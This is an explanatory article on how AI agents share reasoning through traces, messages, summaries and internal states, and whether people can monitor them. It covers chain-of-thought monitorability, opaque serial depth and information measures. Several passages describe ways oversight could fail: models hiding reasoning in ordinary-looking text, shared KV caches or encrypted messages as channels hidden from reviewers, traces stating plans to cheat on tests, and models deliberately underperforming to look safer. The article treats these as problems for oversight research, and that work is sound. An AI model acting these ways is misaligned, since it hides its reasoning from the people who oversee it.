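# Written reasoning as the medium between AI agents: what it carries, how it is reused and whether people can oversee it

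## What reasoning traces are and how agents pass them on

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text. Developers have turned such models into AI agents, which search the web, edit software or read documents on a person's behalf, and they now often set several agents to work on one job. The agents mostly exchange their results in writing. Each agent also works out its own part in writing before it reports anything, and it can write ten thousand words of working but send the next agent a single sentence. The working and the report look alike on a screen, and people often discuss them as though they were one thing.

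### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on all the text so far, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the end. The process then repeats with the longer text, so the model reads what it has already written. The text a model can read at a given moment is its context, which usually holds instructions, the conversation, documents and the model's own earlier output. As the primer *Context Engineering* points out, every token in the context can influence every later prediction, so even the position of a quoted passage can change the output.

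The context has limited room, and filling it causes problems well before it is full. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes "context rot": the more tokens the context holds, the less accurately the model recalls what is in it.

A model can read its own earlier output as it writes, so it can work through a problem in written steps. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, then use both results to write 408. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before its answer, is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT). Researchers first obtained it by prompting models to think out loud. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, contrast that with later reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length before they act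 or answer. In the simplest form of this training, developers reward a correct final answer and don't grade the trace. The trace then takes whatever form helps the model reach the answer, and it can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a stated plan to cheat on a test.

A trace is ordinary text between two special markers. Armin Ronacher's post *what is reasoning* describes software that switches reasoning on by writing the opening marker itself, and the model continues from there. Traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, according to OpenAI, whose newer models also write reasoning between actions.

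A model produces this text through a much larger computation. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These numbers are its internal state, and people cannot read them directly. The model keeps two sets of them per token and layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it need not process the whole text again for each new token. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter and then draws on their values. Within one run, a model can use more information than the words of its trace contain, and Korbak and colleagues accordingly treat traces as incomplete records of the reasoning behind an answer. When agent A sends text to agent B, B normally does not receive A's cache and computes new internal states from the words, although some experimental systems pass the states themselves (latent communication).

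### From a model to a team of agents

Anthropic defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts with one of its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model turns a line of its output into a web search or an edited file, then puts the result back into the context as text. A transcript is the full record of one such run, including its inputs, reasoning, actions, results and messages.

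Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once one can affect what another does or knows. Reid and colleagues count structured calls between programs, plain-language messages and shared files as possible links. *InconLens* (2026) lists four common arrangements: hierarchical, centralised, decentralised, and a pool of messages open to all. The centralised arrangement, in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, splits up the job, gives the parts to subagents and combines their results, is among the most widely used. Willison (2026) found it widely supported in coding tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Elsewhere it was still uncommon in mid-2026; the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose.

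Splitting work this way saves time and lets a system use more tokens than one context could usefully hold. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's own test of a research product, in which a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Splitting the work also saves memory, because an agent that does five independent subtasks in a row still has the first four in its KV cache when it reaches the fifth.

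Epoch AI also expected fixed roles, written into prompts by engineers, to give way to models that divide up a job themselves. Products have since moved in that direction. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, in beta testing in late 2026, a model creates subagents, messages them and waits for their results without the developer having to script these steps. Models therefore increasingly determine how the assignments passed between agents are worded and how much background they include.

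### A late payment

An invented example illustrates the differences. Agent A reads a long supply contract and the related payment records. Agent B, which has read neither, must decide whether the buyer paid one invoice late.

A's reasoning trace runs to several pages. In it, A notes that the contract requires payment within 30 days of the invoice, that the invoice is dated 1 March and reached the buyer on 4 March, and that the money arrived on 2 April. A considers counting the 30 days from receipt, which would put the deadline at 3 April and make the payment on time. A rejects that reading because the contract's definitions tie "invoice" to the printed date, so the deadline was 31 March. Near the end, A notes that the cover page mentions an amendment that is missing from the files and might have changed the payment terms.

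A's message to B is "the payment was late".

A's work could have reached B in several forms, which carry very different amounts of it.

| Form of handover | What B gets in the contract case |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | The dates, both readings, the reason for rejecting one, the doubt, and every false start on the way |
| Summary of the trace or transcript | Probably the dates and the conclusion; the doubt only if the summary keeps it |
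| Deliberate message | Whatever A writes for B, here four words |
| Shared file or board | Whatever A saved there, provided B opens it |
| Training data | Nothing about this payment; perhaps a better general method for reading contracts, if developers trained B's model on traces like A's |

Summaries and messages overlap in practice, since a subagent's closing message is often a summary of its own work. But a message only has to serve its purpose, which may not require condensing a record as a summary does. For example, an agent assigned to find out whether a payment was late can reply "The payment was late" without summarizing how it found out.

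### What current systems forward

In systems with a lead agent and subagents, a subagent usually hands over a short closing message, and its raw trace often goes no further. According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent in its coding agent, Claude Code, starts with a fresh context, and the lead agent passes it only the text of the assignment. Searches, opened files and intermediate results stay inside the subagent. Only its final message returns, word for word apart from a safety scan that disarms text resembling system commands. The lead agent may then condense that message further when it answers the user. In OpenAI's similar design, a subagent's final text goes straight to the agent that created it, though agents can also exchange messages while they work. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding tool Codex, describes returning "distilled takeaways" to the main thread.

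According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. If it used 30,000 tokens and returned 1,500, the lead agent would read one token for every twenty the subagent used. A good part of the rest would be web pages and file contents, so the ratio overstates how much reasoning is lost.

When developers leave an agent's reasoning out of a handover, they mostly do so on purpose. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the lead agent's context, so forwarding its trace nearly defeats the purpose. Garg bases this argument on a single incident and presents it as exploratory. *MadAgents* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator calls on specialised agents. The developers could have added an agent's reasoning to the shared conversation, but decided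 against it after seeing the orchestrator stop moving the work along and repeatedly call the same agent with almost identical instructions. The paper gives no counts, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises, but it suggests that passing on more of an agent's reasoning can make the system work less well.

Vendors also restrict how developers can pass on reasoning. OpenAI gives developers summaries of its models' reasoning on request, but not the raw text. Its models can reuse their own earlier reasoning in a later turn, but the service drops that reasoning when a developer switches to another model family. This is one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic likewise shows at most a summary and attaches the full reasoning in encrypted form, for the developer to send back unchanged. A developer who builds agents A and B on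 these services therefore cannot simply paste A's raw trace into B's context, but can do so with open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves.

Some handovers include much more context. Claude Code can start a subagent as a fork, which copies the conversation so far, and OpenAI's feature has a setting for how much of the context a new subagent receives. In both cases, the subagent still returns its result as a message. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a routing agent hands a query to a specialist with the entire original context, and they see little scope for misunderstanding there. In the contract case, this kind of handover would give B the contract and the payment records. B could then redo A's reading, though that would duplicate A's work.

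Shared files are the other common route. Agents on a second OpenAI service, the Agents API, each have their own context but share a file system, so one agent can read notes that another saves. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a more restricted system, in which every agent writes to a structured memory, only the orchestrator reads it, and subagents never communicate with one another.

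During a long run, an agent can end up in roughly the same position towards its own earlier work as B is towards A's. When the agent's context is nearly full, Claude Code has the model summarise the history and start again from the summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details that only later turn out to matter.

### What B loses, and what a person loses

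The message gives B a conclusion but no way to test it. B cannot tell that the answer depended on two days, or that the other reading of the clause would have reversed it. The most serious problem is that the message sounds certain, although A expressed doubt in its trace. If B is about to recommend a penalty, it needs to know that the amendment is missing. B could ask A or open the contract, but nothing in the four-word message suggests that it should.

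It is unclear whether better merging of reports would fix this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) examined two methods orchestrators use to combine partial results. Both rely on summaries by a language model, and the survey judged them "lossy and uncalibrated". It found no method that explicitly models how uncertain a subagent's claims are. This is a gap in the research and does not show how often doubts are lost in ordinary use.

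If the penalty turns out to be wrong, the fix depends on the cause. A person checking the decision can't tell from the message alone whether A misread a date, chose the wrong reading of the clause, never opened the payment records, or reasoned well from incomplete files.

But the person may be able to see more than B does. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, and Codex lets people open each agent's thread. A reviewer could find there which documents A opened, though if the vendor provides only a summary of the reasoning, the doubt may be missing from the stored record too. In OpenAI's multi-agent beta, B may instead read a message from A that no one at the developer's company can read, because messages between agents reach the developer's application encrypted. Summaries of reasoning are also unavailable, though the application can still log text that subagents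 output as they work. Anyone assessing a system therefore needs to check separately what the receiving agent reads and what people can read.

### A claim in three parts

A broad claim about written reasoning among agents combines three statements, each of which could hold without the others.

The most basic claim is that written reasoning carries most of what agents share. If "written reasoning" means raw traces, current systems with subagents are already evidence against the claim, because agents mostly don't pass their traces on. If it covers messages, summaries and files, the claim is much more plausible, but it is then unclear how much of the reasoning survives in them. Agents that run on the same model also share a lot of knowledge that they never need to send, such as what an invoice is.

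A further claim is that agents can reuse this reasoning in new combinations. Suppose a third agent, C, finds the missing amendment, which extends the payment period to 45 days. If B has A's trace, it can count 45 days from 1 March to get a deadline of 15 April and conclude that the payment was on time. If B has only A's message, it knows the verdict and the new payment period but lacks the dates it needs to work out the answer. Keeping the reasoning therefore has a clear potential benefit. Whether models reliably use the reasoning they receive is an empirical question, and the orchestrator in *MadAgents* is a reason for caution.

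The remaining statement is that text is a bottleneck where people can watch what agents are doing. Korbak and colleagues give the main support for this. They argue that today's models have to use the trace as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand it. They do not claim that the trace contains everything relevant, and they expect that future models may learn to hide their reasoning. Their argument also concerns the trace, not the messages between agents. A reviewer who reads only the messages between A and B sees four clear words of English and has no reason to examine them further.

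## Tracing the paths by which information moves between agents

If agent A's doubt about the missing amendment can reach agent B only in writing, an archive of every message and file contains everything B could have learned from A. If A's internal states can also reach B, the archive may lack the most important part of what B learned. People can often tell which is the case before reading any messages, because it depends on the design of the models and the software that connects them.

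### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information inside the model moves up the stack and forwards through the text. Each layer works on the results of the layer below. Through the KV cache it can also draw on earlier tokens, but only on results from lower in the stack. Layer 20, for instance, can use what layer 19 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 20 or above computed for them.

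Information can return from a model's top layer to its bottom layer only through writing: the model produces a token at the top, and that token enters the bottom layer at the next step. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before, must pass through the written text at some point. A model with 60 layers can do a lot of work in parallel, but it can't do a thousand layers' worth of dependent steps without writing something along the way.

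This shows that some of the information is in the text, but not that people can understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models learn language from human writing, so they tend to use words in a trace roughly as people do. They also distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down to do the task from reasoning that it writes down out of habit. The argument about layers applies only to the first kind. The habit is still useful to anyone reading the trace, but further training could remove it.

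### From one run to several

Agent A can draw on its own KV cache as it works, but agent B can't draw on A's cache if the system exchanges only text. Information is therefore more restricted between agents than within one. Even a single fact that A discovered, without any reasoning, can't reach B unless it appears in something B reads. This step depends only on the two runs being separate, not on the layers.

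Versions of this argument are older than reasoning models. A proposal called externalized reasoning oversight described systems that reason in explicit English, hide nothing in it and leave no step out, so that people can supervise the reasoning itself. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* makes weaker assumptions. It supposes that the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will be built around language models. It also supposes that such a model can't, in one pass through its layers, find an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that it will solve complex tasks by writing English, including prompts to other models. The essay puts the odds of all three at around 20% if such systems arrive before 2030.

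The essay also calculates that if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens still gives a model 400 times as many serial steps as reading alone. It then sketches a safe system of many models working together, in which the text they exchange holds "exactly the information a human would extract from it". This is a goal for designers, but the essay expects some kinds of training to reward models for hiding information in ordinary-looking text.

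### What agents share or work out without writing

Agents that run on the same model share general knowledge because they have the same weights, the numbers set during training. A terse message may also mean more to another copy of the model than to a person, because the copy can often work out how a model like itself would have come to write it. Copies that see the same evidence will often reach the same conclusion without communicating, so matching behaviour is poor evidence of a hidden channel.

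But training set those weights before A opened the contract, so they can't contain the date on this invoice. Agents still have to share what they find out during a job through text, though not what they already knew. If the models keep training while in use, A's experience could also reach B through the weights. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats weight updates in the middle of a run as a hidden path but leaves out training between runs. That is reasonable for judging one run, but someone tracing what a group of agents has learned over several weeks should include training both during and between runs.

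Another objection is that a model can do much of its reasoning in a single pass. Counting 30 days from 1 March takes few steps, and A could probably do it without writing out the calculation. Developers can also train a model to compress several written steps into one pass without adding layers. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require writing as models get better at reasoning internally. The objection is weaker when agents communicate, because A still has to write its answer before B can receive it, however A reached that answer.

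Agents also leave each other code, spreadsheets and images. Extending the argument to these mostly means replacing "reasoning trace" with "everything an agent writes", and a reviewer who knows the programming language can read code too. Tools are harder to deal with. A can write a ten-line program that carries out a million dependent steps and saves only the result for B to read, so the transcript contains the program but not the steps. A program could also encrypt a file so that B's tools can open it but the reviewer's can't. Sheffield and colleagues place tools outside the AI system they measure, so an investigator has to account for them separately.

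### Checking a particular system

These points suggest a way to find out whether text is the bottleneck in a system someone actually runs:

1. List every call to a model that the job involves, including the calls that summarise, route or scan messages.
2. For each call, record everything that enters it: instructions, messages, files, tool results and stored memories.
3. Ask whoever runs the models whether anything enters as numbers instead of text, such as another run's KV cache, memories stored as internal states, or weights that change during the job.
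4. Put a long random code in A's documents. Then block A's messages and files, and see whether B can still produce the code.

If B produces the code in step 4, the list is missing a path. If B doesn't, the test has ruled out only paths that would have carried that code under those conditions, so it can't replace the answers to step 3.

Those answers should be interpreted carefully, because companies also reuse caches for harmless reasons. When two runs begin with the same text, the software may compute the cache for that text once and use it in both. This opens no new path, since B's model would have computed the same numbers from the same words. Cache reuse matters as a path when B receives numbers computed from text that B never reads.

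Agents can also exchange text that is unreadable to the person who needs to read it, as with the encrypted messages in OpenAI's multi-agent beta.

### Opaque serial depth

Many designs pass only some information through text, and for those a number is more useful than a yes or no. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed such a measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable intermediate step.

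Length is defined using circuits, an idea from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation down into simple operations that take at most two inputs each, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four of the additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up. Most of the work in a language model consists of very large sums, so logarithms appear throughout the depth calculation.

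A tiny network shows the counting. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function: depth 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1): depth 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2): depth 3.

The total is 9.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition takes the shallowest:

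depth(*f*) = minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The definition also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a gigantic table listing the right answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. *Opaque* serial depth is the length of the longest path that remains after cutting the computation at every readable point. Nobody can search through all possible circuits, so people calculate the depth of one good circuit and report it as an upper bound. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest in the comparison to 11,662 for the largest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does the calculation in seconds instead of the hours it takes by hand, but it overestimates by about 28%.

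The measure differs greatly between designs. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and *D* numbers per token, depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so a much longer text barely changes it. If the model feeds its internal state back into itself in place of written tokens, the depth is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. If the model keeps a lasting memory of internal states that it can read, process and rewrite, *L*, *T* and *D* no longer limit the depth.

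### What counts as readable

All of this depends on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding either by checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone, or by looking at what training optimised that point for. They admit that either method will involve judgement.

Redwood Research published a more specific version on 10 September 2026, building on the idea of looking at training. A set of outputs counts as readable text under these conditions:

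- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand. Code, structured data, images and audio all qualify, and so do other models' outputs.
- The model can output only tokens that it learned in this way, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning. Invented tokens, blends of several tokens and raw internal states don't qualify.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.
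- Training doesn't treat the tokens as adjustable numbers and send corrections back through them. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this, but state it separately because it is such a likely way for text to lose its ordinary meaning.

The condition about other kinds of data excludes systems that use English as a code for internal states. A developer could train one component to turn internal states into long passages of English and another to turn the passages back. The system would technically communicate in text, but the text's apparent meaning might have little to do with what the receiver extracted from it.

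Redwood's version also uses more powerful basic operations, each of which can be any function from two 32-bit values to one. Largely for that reason, the Gemma 3 model's upper bound falls from 4,490 under the original rules to 1,954 under Redwood's. A depth figure therefore means little without its counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both calculated in the same way.

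### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the number of values the model holds for each token at each layer, and the brackets mean "round up". The first term comes from the large sums within each layer, and the second comes from drawing on all earlier tokens. The 17 covers smaller operations and varies a little between designs. For the Gemma model above, with 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count of 1,954.

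A larger model might have 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Its depth is then 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context would add only 60.

| System built on this model | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One agent with a written trace | 5,160 |
| Ten agents exchanging text | 5,160 |
| Nine subagents passing internal states to one lead agent | 10,320 |
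| Ten agents in a chain, each passing internal states to the next | 51,600 |
| One agent taking 1,000 reasoning steps in internal states | 5,160,000 |

The rows with internal states assume that the final layer's output enters the first layer of the next agent or step, so each handover adds a full pass. When ten agents exchange text, the depth stays at 5,160 however long they talk, because every message ends the path. Nine subagents working in parallel only double the depth, since the longest path runs through one subagent and then the lead agent.

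For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written trace that had a depth above 17,000. They estimate that ordinary growth in model size raises depth by about 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years. The chain of ten would increase depth by as much as more than a decade of that growth, and developers could build it by changing what the agents send each other, without training a larger model.

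Running the same layers more than once also adds depth. A model that runs 32 layers twice has about the depth of one that runs 64 layers once, and according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the looped model isn't inherently harder to monitor. In some looped designs, early loops can also read cached results from later loops on previous tokens. Information can then travel back down the stack without passing through text, and depth grows with every token. Limiting the loops per token doesn't prevent this, so general assurances about depth are hard to interpret without knowing which paths the count includes. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

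### What depth misses

Redwood's conditions concern where a model's language came from, so if training later turns the trace into a shorthand that nobody can follow, the tokens still count as readable and the depth in the example stays at 5,160. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this because it lets a company calculate depth before training starts. They considered also requiring the text to stay legible, but they lean against it because companies would then have a reason to train traces to look like clean English, which could make them a less accurate record of the reasoning.

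Shared KV caches are a more serious gap for anyone studying several agents. Suppose A sends B the four words "the payment was late" together with the cached numbers for those words. A's model computed the numbers after reading the contract and writing several pages of reasoning, so they could reflect the doubt about the amendment. B may therefore be able to draw on much more than the four words a reviewer sees. Yet the depth hardly changes, because B's layer 20 reads numbers that came from A's layer 19, and the path continues up the stack instead of restarting at the bottom. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that sharing parts of a cache could allow worrying hidden communication with only small increases in depth.

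Depth can also overstate the danger. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs a repetitive rescaling procedure twice. Each run has a depth of 100, for a total of 12,200, but handles just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned, so it could hardly conceal a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

An appendix to their paper offers a complementary measure, the largest number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed by any one opaque system. An opaque system is one or more models that interact without readable tokens. A single model that writes its reasoning and a single model that reasons at length in internal states score about the same, since even one pass over a long context takes a huge amount of arithmetic. The measure rises steeply when many agents exchange internal states, because they all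 belong to one opaque system. In the table above, connecting nine subagents to a lead agent this way only doubles the depth, but it multiplies the hidden computation roughly tenfold if each agent does a similar amount of work. Agents that share KV caches also form one opaque system, so this measure should capture what depth misses there.

The count rises in direct proportion to model size, so a gradual increase may mean only that the models got bigger. Sheffield and colleagues intend it for spotting very large jumps. The count also does not show how much information passed between the agents, or whether the receiver used any of it.

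They also warn that although building a capable model that reasons in internal states may take a lot of research and engineering, letting its copies exchange those states may then be easy. Depth is a poor way to detect this step, since such models already have a high depth when they communicate with each other in text.

### Testing models without written reasoning

A model's depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be. Two models of equal depth can still differ widely in how much they achieve within that limit, particularly if developers have trained one of them to do more in each pass. The obvious way to measure this is to prevent a model from writing any reasoning and see which tasks it can still do.

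*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) takes this approach, estimating time horizons for frontier models without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Reviewers want to know how demanding a task could be before a model had to write down some of the work, and a time horizon is closer to this than depth is.

The results are hard to interpret, though. Sheffield and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a model that fails such a test lacks the ability or doesn't try hard to find the answer without writing. Training it on similar tasks would encourage it to try, but heavy training might also teach it new abilities. With too little training, a model could deliberately underperform and appear safer than it is. There is no standard for how much training is right, so it is difficult to compare results across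 models or to know what a single score means. The tests also can't be run until the model exists, whereas a company can calculate depth from the design.

Looking at relative progress avoids part of this problem. Redwood Research suggests measuring how much a new design improves scores without written reasoning, relative to how much it improves scores overall, and comparing the result with the trend in earlier models. A disproportionate rise in scores without written reasoning would suggest that the design makes more hidden reasoning possible, even if the exact scores are unreliable.

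Testers also need to check the test conditions. A model with its reasoning switched off but a programming tool switched on can still reason in a program's comments, so testers have to look at everything it writes. Tasks with many small steps may have shortcuts. If a long calculation ends by multiplying by zero, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the earlier steps.

The same test works on a single handover. In the contract case, a reviewer could give A's model the documents, allow it no trace, and ask only whether the payment was late. If it answers correctly across many contracts with different dates, it doesn't need to write down its reasoning for this kind of task, and a trace that mentions no doubts is weak evidence that the model had none. If it mostly fails, it probably needs the written steps, though a model trained to work without them might still succeed.

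## Measuring how much information a message carries

Even when text is the only path from agent A to agent B, the length of a message is a poor measure of how much information B receives, because a long report can repeat what B already knows and four words can answer B's question. A figure for the information in a message could measure the most that a message of that length can hold, how much it reveals about the material A read, or how much it helps B with its task. These figures can differ a hundredfold for the same message, and people sometimes compare one kind with another.

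The unit in each case is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If B considers "late" and "on time" equally likely, it has one bit of uncertainty, and a reliable answer removes it. For a question *Y* whose possible answers have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(*Y*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If B is already 90% sure, only 0.47 bits remain. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. For a message *M*, it is

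I(*Y*; *M*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *M*)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains after reading *M*.

### The most a message could carry

With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a sender has *V* choices for each token, so there are *V*ᴷ possible messages of *K* tokens. Picking out one of them takes log₂(*V*ᴷ) bits, which gives the upper limit:

capacity = *K* log₂ *V*

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes passing internal states between agents, calculates the most information a 64-token message can carry with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Each token can carry at most 17.2 bits, so the whole message can carry at most about 1,100 bits.

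*Beyond tokens* (2026) compares the 15 to 17 bits of a token with over 40,000 bits in one hidden state, the internal state for one token at one layer. The larger figure measures storage space, not how much information the state carries. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits whether or not the numbers mean anything. Peng and colleagues say that the effective capacity of such states depends on numerical precision and on what the receiver can interpret.

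Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the gap between how much text a vector could hold in principle and how much a model can recover from it. They took a single input vector, the list of numbers a model normally receives for one token, and adjusted it until an unmodified model could reproduce a chosen text from it. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the vector takes up 32,768 bits, enough in principle for about 1,900 tokens. In practice, the model could reproduce up to 512 tokens, and the vector reduced its uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits, or 6% of the vector's size. These results required a separate search for each text, which agents don't carry out when they send a message.

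The stored bits may let a model recite a passage without helping it reason about the content. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) fitted an average of about 1,440 tokens into one vector, from which a larger Llama model reproduced them perfectly. But when they placed such vectors before test material, models did worse on multiple-choice questions, even with the original text still in the context, and failed almost completely when they had to write out their answers.

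In the same experiment, the vectors supplied about 4,400 bits for those 1,440 tokens of ordinary text, or roughly three bits per token, because the model could guess much of a book's wording from what came before. At that rate, a 64-token message would carry about 200 bits, less than a fifth of its capacity.

### The contract case in bits

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose half of all payments are late, and one case in five has an amendment missing from its files. A's verdict is always right when nothing is missing and right half the time when an amendment is missing, whatever the dates, so A is right 90% of the time overall. Suppose also that the invoice is equally likely to bear any of 365 dates, that the buyer is equally likely to pay on any of the next 60 days, and that the contract always allows 30 days.

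| A's message | Most it could carry | What it carries about the documents | What it carries about whether the payment was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (4 tokens) | 69 bits | 1.0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Verdict and any doubt about an amendment (10 tokens) | 172 bits | 1.7 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Verdict, doubt and both dates (25 tokens) | 430 bits | 15.1 bits | 0.80 bits |

The verdict alone leaves B 90% sure, so it removes 0.53 of B's one bit of uncertainty. If A also mentions when an amendment is missing, B can be certain in four cases out of five and knows no more than before in the fifth. The message then removes 0.8 bits on average, about half as much again as the verdict alone.

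The dates add more than 13 bits of information about the documents but nothing to B's answer to its current question, because A has already used them to reach the verdict. Once agent C supplies the missing amendment, the same dates can add up to one bit to B's answer. Trimming messages by how much they help with the current task will therefore tend to remove information that other agents would need later.

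### What summarising loses, and what it can add

If A writes a message *M* using only its context *C*, the message can't contain more information about the answer *Y* than the context did:

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

Under the data processing inequality, a message can't carry more information about the answer than the context it was written from. Anyone who had the context could have written the message, so it gives them no new information. The same limit applies to a chain of summaries. Each summary can keep or lose the information about the answer that was in the previous one, but it can't restore what was already lost.

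*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that one agent with the full context should do at least as well as a team that works from messages about it. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that one agent has all the evidence, and C's amendment was never in A's context. It also assumes that the agent uses the evidence perfectly. An agent with the full contract and payment records has enough information to work out whether the payment was late, but it can still miscount the days or overlook a definition.

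*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. By the usual measure, intercepted messages carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are worthless to someone who can't. The paper instead measures information by how much a message improves the best prediction that a given class of computationally limited readers can make. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, so the inequality no longer holds. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, expressing data in another form adds no information but can make the existing information easier to use. A's verdict, for example, contains far less information than the contract, but B can use it immediately.

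Rewriting can also make information harder to use. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* that a summary can keep everything relevant and still leave a limited receiver close to guessing on a task it could always get right from the raw material. They then rewrote messages in a different form while keeping the target information the same. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark and by 6 points on a benchmark for finding relevant code, but didn't change on a function-calling benchmark.

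In another test, Xie and colleagues gave several receivers identical messages about code. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5 both identified the right target, such as a file, about 73% of the time. When they did, R1 almost always chose the right action too, but GLM-5 did so only about 55% of the time. The messages can't explain this difference, since they were identical. Misunderstanding may not explain all of it either, because some actions were marked wrong when the agent read a file instead of editing it, which could be a sensible precaution.

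### Measuring what a summary keeps

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimated how much summaries reveal about their sources. They studied a simple chain:

source *X* → summary *Z* → answer *Y*

One model reads a document and a question, then writes a summary for that question. Another model answers the question using the summary, without seeing the document.

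To estimate the mutual information between document and summary, they collected *N* documents and had the model write several summaries of each. For each summary *z*, they calculated how probable its exact wording was given its own document, and how probable it was on average across all *N* documents. The estimate is the average, over all the summaries, of

log [ *p*(*z* | its own document) ÷ average of *p*(*z* | document) over all *N* documents ]

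Suppose there are four documents, and a summary has a probability of 0.08 given its own document and practically zero given the others. The average probability across the four documents is 0.02. The ratio of 0.08 to this average is 4, so the estimate is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is just enough to pick one document out of four. If the summary were equally probable given any of them, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would be zero.

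The summarising models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families and mostly had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The answering models included GPT-4o and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. The main tests used the medical records of 20 fictional patients and a collection of company financial reports. Further tests used scientific papers, chat histories and web pages.

Larger summarisers led to higher accuracy with shorter summaries. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 1.6 times the accuracy of the one with 1.5 billion, and its summaries were 4.6 times shorter and conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token. Total information therefore rose only about 1.2 times (5.5 / 4.6), so most of the gain in bits per token came from using fewer words.

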